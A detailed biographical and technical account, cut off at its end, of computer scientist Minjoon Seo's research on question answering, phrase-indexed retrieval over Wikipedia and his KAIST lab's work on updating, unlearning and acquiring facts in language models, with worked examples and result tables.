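# Minjoon Seo: Career and Research from the University of Washington to KAIST

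## Early career and the first question-answering systems, 2008 to 2016

Minjoon Seo (서민준) is a computer scientist who works on how machines store, find and use knowledge. Seo has been a professor at KAIST, the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology, since 2021, and is also chief executive of Config, a robot-data company. According to the news site Wowtale (2026), Seo co-founded Config in January 2025.

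Seo studied electrical engineering and computer science at the University of California, Berkeley, from 2008 to 2012, then worked as a software engineer at the database company Oracle until May 2013. These dates come from *Minjoon Seo*, an online career profile on The Org; a student web page (Seo, 2016) lists Berkeley and Oracle without dates. Seo began graduate study at the University of Washington in Seattle in 2013, under Hannaneh Hajishirzi, Ali Farhadi and Oren Etzioni. Etzioni left in 2014 to run the Allen Institute for AI, a Seattle research institute where Seo spent three summers. In the doctoral dissertation, *Neural Interface for Web-Scale Knowledge*, Seo (2020) says an internship there with Aniruddha Kembhavi inspired the choice of subject.

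Nearly all of Seo's papers from these years are about question answering, in which a machine takes a question together with some source of information and returns an answer. An early exception was BiliCam, a 2014 phone system for monitoring jaundice in newborns, on which Seo was third of seven authors.

### Solving geometry questions

The first source was the geometry section of the SAT, the American college admission test. Each question has a short text, a diagram and five answer choices, and often cannot be answered from the text alone. For instance, only the diagram may show that two lines cross at a particular point.

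In *Diagram Understanding in Geometry Questions*, Seo, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2014) presented a program that finds the points, lines and circles in a diagram and matches them to phrases in the text, such as "circle O". It did not yet solve the questions. They scored it with F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the program's findings that are right) and recall (the share of the true items that it finds). F1 rose by more than 17% for finding the elements and by 25% for matching them to the text.

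A year later, *Solving Geometry Problems* (Seo, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2015) presented the solver, GeoS. It translates a problem's text and diagram into literals, which are small logical statements such as Parallel(AC, DE) or Equals(LengthOf(DB), 4), and then looks for the answer choice consistent with them. In one example, a line DE parallel to AC cuts triangle ABC. DB is 4, AD is 8 and DE is 5, and the task is to find AC.

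GeoS begins by generating far more literals than are true. A classifier trained on annotated questions scores each one using cues in the sentence, such as the distance between the two words. The true Parallel(AC, DE) scores 0.91, but the false Parallel(AC, DB) still scores 0.74. GeoS also compares the lines drawn in the diagram and gives the false literal a score of 0.02, which is low enough to override the text score. A high diagram score is less reliable because exam diagrams are often not to scale, so GeoS adds it to the text score.

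Next it builds a set of literals one at a time, always adding the one that most improves a combined score. The score is higher when the literals fit the text and the diagram, and when they cover the question's wording without repetition. Finding the best possible set is NP-hard, meaning that nobody knows a fast exact method. But the score has diminishing returns, a property called submodularity, and for such functions the greedy procedure gives a reliable approximation.

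GeoS also uses the diagram to find facts missing from the text, here that A, D and B lie on one line. A numerical solver then tests each answer choice by searching for positions and lengths that satisfy every literal at once, and GeoS gives an answer only when exactly one choice fits. In this problem, AB is 12 and DB is 4, so the large triangle's sides are three times as long as the small one's, and AC must be 15.

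On 55 questions from official SAT exams, GeoS got 27 right and 1 wrong and left 27 blank. With the SAT's quarter-point penalty for a wrong answer, it scored 26.75 points, or 49%. It scored 61% on 64 practice questions. Its score on the official questions fell to 5% without the diagram parser and to 10% without the text parser. Seo and colleagues called the system fully automated, although they supplied the correct reading of the letters and numbers printed in each diagram.

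They also wrote the logical language by hand, with 13 object types and 94 functions and predicates. This is feasible for plane geometry but much harder to imagine for ordinary prose, and Seo's next papers relied on learned vectors instead.

### Vectors, attention and two smaller systems

Reading comprehension is the task of answering a question from a supplied passage. A neural network cannot compute with words directly, so it represents each word, phrase or question as a vector, a list of numbers, so that related items have similar lists. A common measure of similarity is the dot product, which is calculated by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results.

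Attention uses such similarities to weight each part of a text by its relevance to another part, and then takes the weighted average. The weights must be positive and add up to 1, so a function called softmax raises the number e to the power of each score and divides each result by their sum. Scores of 2 and 0, for example, become weights of 0.88 and 0.12.

*A Diagram Is Worth A Dozen Images* (Kembhavi, Salvato et al., 2016), with Seo as fourth author, applied these tools to school science. Its dataset, AI2D, has more than 5,000 diagrams of topics such as food webs and water cycles, and more than 15,000 multiple-choice questions. Each diagram comes with a graph whose nodes are drawings, text boxes, arrows and arrowheads, and whose links represent ten kinds of relationship. The paper's network turns each relationship into a vector, does the same for the question combined with each answer choice,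 and picks the choice that best matches one of the relationships. It reached 38.47% accuracy, compared with 32.90% for a standard image-question network trained on the same data and 25% for random guessing among four choices.

*Query-Reduction Networks for Question Answering* (Seo, Min and colleagues, 2016) addressed questions that require several facts in the right order. The network processes a story one sentence at a time and updates the question as it goes. Suppose the question is "Where is the apple?" and in the first sentence Sandra picks it up. The network changes the question's vector to one that roughly means "Where is Sandra?" When Sandra drops the apple and Daniel takes it, the vector shifts to Daniel, and a later sentence places him in the hallway. The update is hₜ = zₜcₜ + (1 − zₜ)hₜ₋₁, where hₜ is the question after sentence t, cₜ is the proposed rewrite and zₜ is a relevance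 score between 0 and 1. If a sentence is irrelevant, zₜ is near 0 and the question stays almost the same.

Because no proposed rewrite depends on the previous one, a graphics processor can compute them all in parallel, which made the network 6.2 times faster. On bAbI, a set of 20 tasks with machine-generated stories, the average error was 9.9% with 1,000 training examples per task and 0.3% with 10,000. On real dialogues, however, the error stayed near 49%. Seo mentored the second author, Sewon Min, who was an undergraduate intern.

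### Bidirectional Attention Flow

The best-known paper of the period depended on a new dataset, *SQuAD*. Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) paid crowdworkers to write 107,785 questions about passages from 536 Wikipedia articles. Every answer is a span, a run of consecutive words in the passage. For example, if a passage says that precipitation falls under gravity, the answer to "What causes precipitation to fall?" is "gravity".

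SQuAD has two scores. Exact match is the percentage of answers that exactly match a human answer, ignoring punctuation and the words "a", "an" and "the". F1 measures overlap in words, so a near miss earns partial credit. If the human answer is "articles 1 to 7", a system that returns "1 to 7" scores 0% for exact match but 86% for F1. Rajpurkar and colleagues estimated human performance at 77.0% for exact match and 86.8% for F1 by comparing one person's answers with other people's.

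*Bidirectional Attention Flow for Machine Comprehension* (Seo, Kembhavi and colleagues, 2016) introduced a network called BiDAF, most of which Seo built as an intern at the Allen Institute. BiDAF keeps a separate vector for every word in the passage until it produces the answer. Many earlier systems used attention to compress the passage into a single vector before answering, which loses information.

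It starts by giving each word two vectors. One comes from GloVe, a ready-made table of word vectors. A small network computes the other from the word's characters, which helps with rare words that the table lacks. A recurrent network, which processes words in sequence and carries a running state, then passes over the text in both directions so that each word's vector also reflects its neighbours. In the trained model, this step changes the passage words closest to "When" from words such as "after" and "before" to mostly years, such as 1945 and 1991.

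BiDAF then compares every passage word with every question word. If hₜ is the vector of passage word t and uⱼ is the vector of question word j, the similarity is

Sₜⱼ = w · [hₜ ; uⱼ ; hₜ ∘ uⱼ]

The semicolons join the lists end to end, ∘ multiplies two lists entry by entry, and w is a list of weights set in training.

An example with invented numbers shows the arithmetic. The passage is "Anna left Rome" and the question is "Who left?". Each vector has two entries instead of the real 200, roughly "is a person" and "has to do with leaving". In the question, "Who" is (1, 0) and "left" is (0, 1). In the passage, "Anna" is (2, 0), "left" is (0, 1) and "Rome" is (−1, 0). We set w to (0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1) so that only the multiplied part counts. For "Anna" and "Who", the joined list is (2, 0, 1, 0, 2, 0) and the similarity is 2.

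| Passage word | Similarity to "Who" | Similarity to "left" | Attention to "Who" | Attention to "left" | Weight within passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 2 | 0 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.67 |
| left | 0 | 1 | 0.27 | 0.73 | 0.24 |
| Rome | −1 | 0 | 0.27 | 0.73 | 0.09 |

Attention from passage to question applies softmax along each row, weighting the question words by their relevance to that passage word. The weighted average of the question vectors is aₜ, which is (0.88, 0.12) for "Anna". Attention from question to passage applies softmax to the largest similarity in each row (2, 1 and 0). The resulting weights, shown in the last column, are highest for the passage words that most closely match a question word. Averaging the passage vectors with these weights gives one vector m, about (1.24, 0.24), which BiDAF uses for every passage word.

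For each passage word, BiDAF then joins four pieces into one list, [hₜ ; aₜ ; hₜ ∘ aₜ ; hₜ ∘ m]. For "Anna" this is (2, 0, 0.88, 0.12, 1.76, 0, 2.48, 0). Further recurrent layers process these lists and produce two probabilities for each word, one that the answer starts there and one that it ends there. BiDAF multiplies the start probability of a span's first word by the end probability of its last word, and chooses the span with the highest product. The last word can't come before the first. If the start probabilities for the three words are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, and the end probabilities are 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2, BiDAF chooses "Anna" alone, which has 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56, while the whole sentence has 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16.

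On the SQuAD test set, a single BiDAF model scored 68.0 for exact match and 77.3 for F1. An ensemble of 12 training runs scored 73.3 and 81.1, the best on the public leaderboard in early December 2016. Microsoft's R-Net, also a single model, scored slightly higher than the single BiDAF model, at 68.4 and 77.5.

Seo and colleagues also tested the model on SQuAD's development set with parts removed. The full model scored 67.7 on exact match and 77.3 on F1. Without attention from passage to question, the scores dropped to 57.2 and 67.7. Without attention from question to passage, they dropped to 63.6 and 73.7. Passage-to-question attention therefore mattered more, though each figure comes from a single training run, which makes the smaller drop less certain. In a sample of 50 wrong answers, half had only the wrong boundaries, like the "1 to 7" above, and 2% needed information from more than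 one sentence.

### Adversarial tests and pretrained transformers

The survey *Neural Machine Reading Comprehension* (2019) lists BiDAF among the representative models with two-way attention, a technique that many later systems adopted. But soon after such models appeared, researchers began to question what they had learned.

Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, added one misleading sentence to the end of each passage. To write it, they changed the names, numbers or adjectives in the question, attached a made-up answer and had crowdworkers fix the grammar. One question was which quarterback was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII. BiDAF correctly returned John Elway, but after they added a sentence about a Jeff Dean who wore number 37 in "Champ Bowl XXXIV", it returned Jeff Dean.

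In Jia and Liang's test, the average F1 across sixteen models fell from 75.4 to 36.4. The single BiDAF fell from 75.5 to 34.3 and the ensemble from 80.0 to 34.2, so the ensemble lost its advantage. This version of the test is harsh because it keeps the worst result from up to five candidate sentences. With one sentence chosen at random, the single BiDAF still dropped to 45.7, while human F1 fell only from 92.6 to 89.2. Jia and Liang concluded that the models could not tell a sentence that answers the question from one that shares words with it. This is unsurprising for BiDAF, since its similarity matrix gives high scores to that kind of overlap.

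Pretraining on a much larger scale replaced BiDAF. In *BERT*, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) pretrained a transformer, a network built mainly from layers of attention, on about 3.3 billion words from books and Wikipedia by hiding some of the words and having it predict them. They then adapted it to SQuAD with a short round of further training. BiDAF encodes the passage and question separately before applying attention between them, while BERT takes both as one sequence and uses the same attention layers to encode and relate them. Like BiDAF, it picks the answer by scoring start and end words. Its best SQuAD scores were 87.4 for exact match and 93.2 for F1, above the updated human figures of 82.3 and 91.2. The larger BERT model has 340 million trained weights, compared with about 2.6 million in BiDAF.

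In a 2017 project led by Min, Seo's group had trained BiDAF on one question-answering dataset and then tuned it on a different one, with better results than earlier systems. Seo later described the work as an early sign of how effective such transfer would be. But both BiDAF and BERT still had to process the passage again for every new question, which is manageable for one paragraph but impractical for all of Wikipedia. Seo turned to that problem next.

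## Answering questions from all of Wikipedia, and the years at Naver, 2017 to 2020

Open-domain question answering means answering a question from a very large collection of text, such as all of Wikipedia, with no passage supplied. English Wikipedia has about 3 billion words in 5 million articles. Jinhyuk Lee, one of Seo's main collaborators on the project, wrote in his history of it, *Phrase Retrieval and Beyond* (2021), that the larger BERT model reads about 51 words a second on a single processor, so reading all of English Wikipedia for one question would take 681 days.

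The usual way around this was a pipeline. DrQA, which Danqi Chen and colleagues presented in 2017, uses a search engine to pick five articles and then runs a neural reader on them. If the search engine picks the wrong articles, the reader cannot find the answer. Without a graphics processor, the reader takes a long time to process even five articles. Seo's idea was to do the reading before anyone asks a question.

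### Indexing every phrase

Seo began this work as an intern at Google in 2017, with Tom Kwiatkowski and Ankur Parikh, and later called the internship the cornerstone of the PhD. The first result was *Phrase-Indexed Question Answering* (Seo, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2018). A phrase is any run of one or more consecutive words, up to a fixed length. One encoder computes a vector for every phrase in a document. Another turns the question into a vector of the same size, and the answer is the phrase whose vector has the highest dot product with the question's vector.

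In symbols, an ordinary reader scores a phrase a with a function F(Q, D, a) of the question Q, the document D and the phrase. The new method requires that

F(Q, D, a) = G(Q) · H(D, a)

Since H does not depend on the question, a computer can work it out once and store it.

Seo and colleagues' slides for *Phrase-Indexed Question Answering* illustrate this with the sentence "Barack Obama (1961-present) was the 44th President of the United States." The question "When was Obama born?" should be closest to "1961", and "Who is the 44th President of the U.S.?" should be closest to "Barack Obama". The vector for "1961" therefore has to reflect the surrounding words, because nothing in the number itself connects it with Obama's birth.

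This separation reduces accuracy. BiDAF and BERT compare the words of the question with the words of the passage, so they can search the passage for something specific. A phrase encoder has to represent each phrase with one vector that works for any question someone might ask. The vector for "Barack Obama" should be close to the vector for a question about the 44th president and also to the vector for one about people born in 1961. The phrase and the question are then compared only through a single dot product.

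On SQuAD, with the passage supplied, the best phrase-indexed model of 2018 reached an F1 of 62.7, compared with 89.3 for the best unrestricted model. But the phrase-indexed model could search more than a million words a second on a consumer processor, while BiDAF could search fewer than a thousand. Seo and colleagues had not yet built an index of Wikipedia, which they estimated would need about 15 terabytes.

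### The dense-sparse phrase index

Lee joined the project in November 2018 as an intern at Naver, the Korean internet company where Seo already worked. The two shared first authorship equally on *Real-Time Open-Domain Question Answering with Dense-Sparse Phrase Index* (Seo, Lee and colleagues, 2019), which presented DenSPI, a system that covers all of English Wikipedia.

DenSPI gives each phrase two vectors. The dense vector has 961 numbers and captures meaning and grammar. BERT produces 480 of them from the phrase's first word and 480 from its last. The remaining number measures whether those two words belong together as the ends of one phrase. Suppose a text reads "Barack Obama was the 44th President of the US. He was also a lawyer." If asked for Obama's job, a system without this number might return everything from "44th" to "lawyer", because "44th" is a plausible start and "lawyer" is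 a plausible end.

The sparse vector records exact words, because dense vectors alone tend to confuse names and dates with similar meanings. It has about 17 million entries, one for each word or pair of adjacent words, and nearly all of them are zero. An entry is large when the word is frequent in the article but rare elsewhere, a weighting known as tf-idf. Words in the phrase's own paragraph get extra weight. A phrase's score is the dot product of the dense vectors plus a scaled-down dot product of the sparse ones.

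Storage was the main engineering problem. With phrases of up to 20 words, Wikipedia has about 60 billion of them, and their dense vectors would fill about 240 terabytes. Seo and colleagues reduced this in three steps:

- Phrases that begin at the same word share a start vector, and phrases that end at the same word share an end vector. Storing each vector once, with pointers to it, brought the total down to 12 terabytes.
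- A small classifier discarded vectors for words that were unlikely to begin or end any answer, which left 5 terabytes.
- Rounding each number from four bytes to one left 1.2 terabytes, plus up to half a terabyte of supporting data.

The whole system fits on a server with four graphics processors and a 2-terabyte drive, and takes about a week to build.

No available software could search both kinds of vector at once on this scale, so DenSPI searches in stages. It either finds the five best articles by their sparse vectors and then compares the phrases in them, or finds the 1,000 best dense vectors and re-ranks them with the sparse ones. A hybrid version does both and merges the results. The team tested all three methods on SQuAD questions without giving DenSPI the passages.

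| System | Exact match | Seconds per question | Articles considered |
|---|---|---|---|
| DrQA | 29.8 | 35 | 5 |
| DenSPI, sparse first | 33.3 | 0.60 | 5 |
| DenSPI, dense first | 28.5 | 0.51 | 815 |
| DenSPI, hybrid | 36.2 | 0.81 | 817 |

The hybrid was 6.4 points more accurate than DrQA and 43 times as fast. The paper's headline figure of 58 times is for the sparse-first version, which was less accurate than the hybrid. Without the sparse vectors, the score for dense-first search fell from 28.5 to 11.2.

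Considering more articles helped DenSPI with some questions. For a question about what can hurt a teacher's mental and physical health, DrQA answered "substance abuse" from the article "Mental health", while DenSPI found "occupational stress" in the article "Teacher". But DenSPI also named Oakland as the fifth-largest city in California, apparently because it matched "largest" but not "fifth".

Slower systems were more accurate. Weaver, which reads 25 articles for every question, scored 42.3. When given the passage, DenSPI had an F1 of 81.7, which was 9.2 points below BERT's. This gap was much smaller than the one between the 2018 model and its rivals, largely because DenSPI uses BERT as its encoder.

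The speed advantage also depends on the benchmark. Lee, Sung and colleagues timed the systems again in *Learning Dense Representations of Phrases at Scale* (2020). On ordinary processors, DenSPI answered 2.4 questions a second, only four times DrQA's rate of 0.6. DrQA also needs just 26 gigabytes of storage.

### Learned sparse vectors and DensePhrases

Tf-idf gives the same weights to every phrase in a paragraph. Lee, Seo and colleagues (2019), in *Contextualized Sparse Representations for Real-Time Open-Domain Question Answering*, illustrated the problem with a sentence about the Amazon, where the area of forest lost rose from 415,000 to 587,000 square kilometres between 1991 and 2000. Answering how much had been lost by 1991 requires choosing between the two figures, but tf-idf gives "1991" a weight of 0.23 for both. The paper's method, SPARC, gives "1991" a weight of 1.00 for 415,000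 and 0.21 for 587,000.

SPARC learns these weights with a form of attention. For the first and last words of a phrase, it scores how relevant each word in the surrounding text is, replaces negative scores with zero, and enters the rest in a vector with about a billion dimensions. The dot product of two such vectors depends only on the words and word pairs that the question and the text share, so training needs only the entries for those, not the full vectors.

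Adding SPARC to DenSPI raised exact match on the SQuAD questions from 36.2 to 40.7, at 0.78 seconds per question. On CuratedTREC, a set based on real users' questions, the score rose from 31.6 to 35.7. The best pipeline scored higher on SQuAD, at 53.0, but took 84 seconds per question. *Answering Questions on COVID-19 in Real-Time* (2020) used DenSPI with SPARC to search for answers about the pandemic.

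SPARC also increased the index to 1.5 terabytes and complicated the search. Lee spent about a year looking for dense vectors good enough to work alone, and developed DensePhrases with Danqi Chen at Princeton and others. Seo was not an author.

The improvement in DensePhrases comes mostly from better training. A language model (a neural network trained to predict the next piece of a text) generates extra questions about the names in each passage, so that the phrase encoder learns to distinguish similar candidates such as Prince Charles and Prince George. The encoder also learns to reject the correct answers to other questions, including answers saved from recent rounds of training. Once the index is complete, Lee and colleagues continue training only the question encoder, so they can adapt the system to new kinds of questions without rebuilding billions of vectors.

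### Retrieving passages and reading them

Meanwhile, the pipeline approach had improved. Vladimir Karpukhin and colleagues, including Seo's earlier co-author Sewon Min, presented DPR in 2020. It replaces the keyword search with a vector search, but computes one vector for each passage instead of one for each phrase. It then runs a BERT reader on the passages it finds. The reader compares the question directly with the passage, which a phrase index does not do, but only for a few passages at a time.

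Lee and colleagues compared the two approaches on SQuAD and on Natural Questions, which consists of questions that people typed into Google.

| System | Accuracy, Natural Questions | Accuracy, SQuAD | Storage (GB) | Questions per second, no graphics processor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPR | 41.5 | 24.1 | 76 | 0.04 |
| DenSPI | 8.1 | 36.2 | 1,200 | 2.4 |
| DenSPI with SPARC | 14.5 | 40.7 | 1,547 | 1.7 |
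| DensePhrases | 40.9 | 38.0 | 320 | 13.6 |

DenSPI's score of 8.1 shows a serious weakness. The crowdworkers who wrote the SQuAD questions could see the passage and tended to reuse its words, which favours a system that relies on word matching. People searching Google don't know what the answer page says. DenSPI was trained only on SQuAD, but Lee reports that adding Natural Questions to the early models' training data made little difference.

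DensePhrases nearly matched DPR on Natural Questions and was far faster. A 2021 successor cut the index to 74 gigabytes. Even so, Lee wrote that year that the dominant approach was still retrieving text and then reading it to find the answer.

Seo worked on that approach too, with Sohee Yang, a Naver colleague who became a KAIST student. In *Designing a Minimal Retrieve-and-Read System for Open-Domain Question Answering*, Yang and Seo (2021) shrank a DPR system by a factor of 160, from 77.5 gigabytes to 485 megabytes.

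Most of the saving came from discarding passages. A classifier trained to predict which passages were likely to contain answers kept 1.2 million of 21 million, which saved 70.5 gigabytes and lowered exact match by 2.7 points. Yang and Seo then switched to a smaller version of BERT and shortened the passage vectors. DPR uses three separate networks to encode questions, encode passages and read the passages for answers, but Yang and Seo trained one network to do all three, partly by having it imitate the answer scores of a full-sized reader. Finally, they rounded the stored numbers and compressed the files, with almost no further loss of accuracy.

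On the test set of EfficientQA, a 2020 competition for compact systems, the reduced system scored 32%, against 36% for the full DPR. Among systems under 500 megabytes, it came second in automatic scoring and first when people judged the answers. A language model of the same size that used only parametric knowledge, the information stored in its trained weights, scored 18%, and a version more than ten times larger scored 28%. Retrieval was therefore a better use of limited storage, at least for short factual questions. The discarded passages probably matter more for obscure questions, which were one of the reasons for indexing all of Wikipedia.

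### Naver, awards and workshops

According to The Org, Seo worked at Naver from January 2018 to January 2021 as a research scientist and as an engineering and research manager, and led a group called the Parsing Team. Other records fit these dates but don't confirm the exact months or titles. The 2018 phrase-indexing paper lists Seo at Clova AI, Naver's artificial intelligence group, and the 2021 paper with Yang lists both KAIST and Naver. In the dissertation, Seo mentions spending the last two and a half years of the PhD studying remotely from Korea because of mandatory military service.

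Parsing here meant turning a photographed document into organised data. Optical character recognition (OCR) can read the characters on a receipt, but another program has to work out which number is a price, a quantity or the total. Seo's publication list at ML Anthology includes CORD, a 2019 dataset of receipts for this task. Wonseok Hwang, a Naver colleague, was the lead author of a later paper with Seo on extracting information from document images with one model instead of a chain of separate programs. Hwang and Seo also worked on translating ordinary questions into database queries.

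Seo received the 2018 Key Scientific Challenges Award from the Allen Institute for AI and a 2019 Facebook Fellowship, according to Facebook's profile of Seo. Seo also co-organised the first two Workshops on Machine Reading for Question Answering, in 2018 and 2019, a 2018 tutorial on standardized tests as benchmarks for AI, and a 2020 workshop on representation learning for language.

### The dissertation

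Seo finished the PhD in 2020 with the dissertation *Neural Interface for Web-Scale Knowledge*. It groups the earlier papers under three challenges: making sense of unstructured text (BiDAF), using extremely large amounts of it (DenSPI and SPARC), and reasoning over it (the query-reduction network).

Seo observes that individual facts do not generalize. A model that has seen enough film reviews can judge a new one, but knowing when Einstein and Bohr were born does not help it work out when Tesla was born. To answer questions like that, a model needs access to a source, and the research problem is how to connect the model to that source.

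In the closing chapter, Seo proposed a universal knowledge interface, a module that researchers could attach to any model to let it look things up. A fact such as the area of Seattle might appear in a sentence, a table or a database, and Seo wanted to represent all of these as vectors in one searchable memory. He suggested that even translation systems might benefit. He also noted that one vector per fact might not be enough, that the dot product might be too crude a measure, and that training a model together with such a large memory would take a lot of computation. The phrase index had tested only the text part of this plan.

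By then, researchers had found that very large language models memorise many facts during pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, and can answer questions without any external source. Seo called this competing approach promising but objected that few institutions could afford to train such models. It was also hard to delete or update a fact stored in a model's weights, or to make sure the model had learned it. Seo recommended research on storing facts in weights, on storing them externally, and on ways to combine the two.

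## The KAIST laboratory and its work on what language models know, from 2021

Seo joined KAIST's Kim Jaechul Graduate School of AI in 2021 and set up the Language and Knowledge Lab (LK Lab), which studies how machines encode knowledge, access it and use it to produce text. The lab's news page lists seven starting members: Sohee Yang, Miyoung Ko, Soyoung Yoon, Joel Jang, Jinkyung Jo, Eunbi Choi and Hyunji Lee. The group has also worked on Korean legal texts, weather data and phishing detection, and taught a course on AI for law in autumn 2022.

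The table lists one paper for each of the main students and the conference that published it. Students led all the papers described below, and Seo is the last author on each.

| Student | Main paper | At the lab and afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Joel Jang | Knowledge unlearning, ACL 2023 | Master's student, 2021 to 2023; at the University of Washington by 2024 |
| Sohee Yang | Minimal retrieve-and-read system, NAACL 2021 | Joined 2021; left for a PhD at University College London and an internship at DeepMind |
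| Hyunji Lee | Training with and without context, EACL 2026 | Joined 2021 as a master's student, later a PhD student |
| Seonghyeon Ye | TemporalWiki, EMNLP 2022 (with Jang) | Joined 2022 |
| Hoyeon Chang | How models acquire facts, NeurIPS 2024 | Joined 2022 |
| Jiyeon Kim | Knowledge entropy, ICLR 2025 (with Hyunji Lee) | Joined 2023 |
| Seungone Kim | Prometheus, ICLR 2024 | Joined 2023 |

Researchers commonly test a model's parametric knowledge, the facts stored in its weights, by having it fill the gap in a sentence such as "Dante was born in ___". The lab's students worked on the three problems Seo had raised in his dissertation: updating such facts, deleting them and making sure a model has learned them.

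### Updating stored facts

The obvious way to update a model is to continue its pretraining on recent text, but it then tends to forget older facts. Jang, Ye and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Continual Knowledge Learning of Language Models*, measured this trade-off. They took T5, a model with about 737 million weights that had learned mostly from web pages collected in April 2019, and trained it further on 221,779 recent news articles. They then tested three kinds of knowledge: facts that should stay the same (Barack Obama's birthplace), facts that had changed (Cristiano Ronaldo's move from Juventus to Manchester United) and new facts (the winner of the 2020 US election). Their measure, FUAR, is roughly the number of old facts lost for each fact gained:

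FUAR = loss on unchanged facts ÷ (gain on changed facts + gain on new facts)

If a model loses 3 points on unchanged facts and gains 2 on changed facts and 4 on new ones, its FUAR is 0.5. A lower FUAR is better, and 0 means the model forgot nothing. In most of the experiments, methods that add new weights to the model performed best, although they need more memory. Repeating the same articles during training was a major cause of forgetting.

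News articles go out of date too, so Jang, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *TemporalWiki*, built a benchmark that researchers can keep extending. Researchers train a model only on the differences between consecutive snapshots of English Wikipedia, then test it on the matching changes in Wikidata, a database of facts. With suitable methods, the model predicted text at least as well as one trained on the whole snapshot, using a twelfth of the computation. A later benchmark, *TiC-LM* (2025), includes a Wikipedia test that expands on TemporalWiki and covers general language as well as facts. Continued pretraining is still a standard approach, and the survey *Bring Your Own Knowledge* (2025) reviews its use for updating facts, adapting models to specialist fields and adding languages.

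### Unlearning private text

Language models can also reproduce parts of their training data word for word, including names, phone numbers and email addresses. In 2021 the Korean chatbot Iruda gave out real people's home addresses and bank account numbers. Where people have a legal right to have their personal data deleted, a company might have to remove the data and retrain the model from scratch, which is extremely expensive for a large model.

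Jang, Yoon and colleagues (2022), in *Knowledge Unlearning for Mitigating Privacy Risks in Language Models*, proposed a much cheaper method, which Jang developed during an internship at LG AI Research. It runs ordinary training backwards on the text to be removed. A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For a text x with tokens x₁ to x_T, the usual training loss is

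L(x) = −Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

where p is the probability that the model gives to each token after seeing the ones before it. If the model gives the next digit of a phone number a probability of 0.9, that digit adds only 0.11 to the loss. At a probability of 0.01 it adds 4.6. Pretraining adjusts the weights to make the loss smaller. Unlearning reverses the sign and makes it larger, so the correct next token becomes less likely.

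If this continues for too long, it damages the rest of the model, so Jang and colleagues needed a rule for when to stop. They used two measures of memorisation:

- Memorisation accuracy is the share of tokens that the model guesses correctly when it sees the real text up to that point.
- Extraction likelihood imitates an attack. The model receives the opening of the text and writes the rest. The score is the share of ten-token runs in its output that also occur in the real continuation, averaged over openings of every length.

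Training stops when both scores are no higher than the model's average on 10,000 texts it has never seen. These thresholds are above zero because some text is easy to guess. For the largest model in the study, they were 34.0% for memorisation accuracy and 5.5% for extraction likelihood.

Jang and colleagues tested three sizes of GPT-Neo, an open family of models, on 200-token passages known to be fairly easy to extract. The table shows averages before and after unlearning, over five random sets of 32 passages.

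| Weights | Extraction likelihood (%) | Memorisation accuracy (%) | Accuracy on nine other tasks (%) | Dialogue F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 30.9 → 1.0 | 77.4 → 27.4 | 43.4 → 39.9 | 9.4 → 2.6 |
| 1.3 billion | 67.6 → 1.9 | 92.2 → 30.4 | 49.8 → 49.7 | 11.5 → 8.5 |
| 2.7 billion | 70.4 → 1.6 | 93.4 → 31.0 | 52.3 → 51.9 | 11.5 → 11.1 |

Larger models had memorised more, but they forgot the passages in fewer rounds of training and lost less of their other ability. In one example, the 1.3-billion-weight model was given the first 100 tokens of a page of publishers' addresses. It could reproduce the rest of the page before unlearning, but only about 3% of it afterwards. Unlearning 32 passages took about 3.5 million times less computation than pretraining a model of that size.

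Unlearning also does some damage that the accuracy figures don't measure. The largest model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose from 10.4 to 17.9 on a sample of text similar to its training data. Jang and colleagues think that unlearning spreads probability more evenly over the possible next tokens while usually leaving the same token most likely, which would explain why multiple-choice scores barely change. The damage also depends on which text is unlearned. After a fixed amount of unlearning, average accuracy fell by 0.4 points when the unlearned passages came from company emails and by 4.5 points when they came from patents.

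Removing 128 passages at once was much more harmful, lowering average accuracy to about 44% in both of the larger models, from 49.8% and 52.3%. But when Jang and colleagues divided the same passages into four groups of 32 and unlearned one group after another, accuracy hardly changed. The earlier groups stayed forgotten, and the later ones needed only one or two rounds. Jang and colleagues suggest that the passages resemble one another, so unlearning the first group partly unlearns the rest. Fewer rounds would mean less damage, but the researchers did not test this explanation.

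It is also unclear whether the text is gone. Both measures check what the model produces when it is given part of the original passage and always chooses the most likely next token. Low scores mean that this attack fails, but some trace of the passage could remain in the weights, or a different prompt could bring it out. The tests also look for the exact wording, so a model could pass them and still state the same private fact in other words. Jang and colleagues acknowledge that real attacks may be more sophisticated than theirs.

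A later review, *A Study of Privacy-preserving Language Modeling Approaches* (2025), makes a similarly narrow claim, that the method can protect against targeted extraction attacks. The review also cites a 2022 finding by Nicholas Carlini and colleagues that unlearning can reduce other people's privacy. That finding came from image models, and Jang and colleagues had left the question open for language models. The method is therefore a low-compute way to stop a model from reproducing a known passage, but it doesn't prove that the passage has been deleted.

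### How models acquire facts

In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) added invented facts to a model's training data to study how facts get into its weights. They used OLMo, an open model whose developers have published its training data and its checkpoints, which are copies saved partway through training. The researchers could therefore resume pretraining from a checkpoint almost exactly as it had originally run.

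Chang and colleagues used GPT-4 to write 120 passages about things that don't exist, such as the "Zorgon-Calidus government" of Mars. They trained the model under study on a third of the passages once, on another third ten times in identical wording, and on the rest ten times in different wordings, with repetitions 100 training steps (updates of the weights) apart. They then continued training on ordinary data and, after every step, measured the probability the model gave to the correct ending of test sentences. Some of these sentences came straight from a passage, some were paraphrases, and some required combining several facts.

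Each time the model saw a passage, the probability of the correct ending jumped, then gradually fell. Repeated exposures added up because the next one came before the previous gain had disappeared. The gains were largest for the original sentences, smaller for paraphrases and smallest for combined facts, though the model forgot combined facts more slowly.

Forgetting followed a regular curve. If R is the share of the total gain that remains, measured in log probability, then between steps t₁ and t₂ after the peak

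R(t₂) − R(t₁) ≈ −a · log(t₂ / t₁)

where a larger a means faster forgetting. The model therefore loses as much between steps 10 and 100 as between steps 100 and 1,000. Chang and colleagues call this a power law because a straight-line fall in log probability against log time means that the probability itself falls as a power of time.

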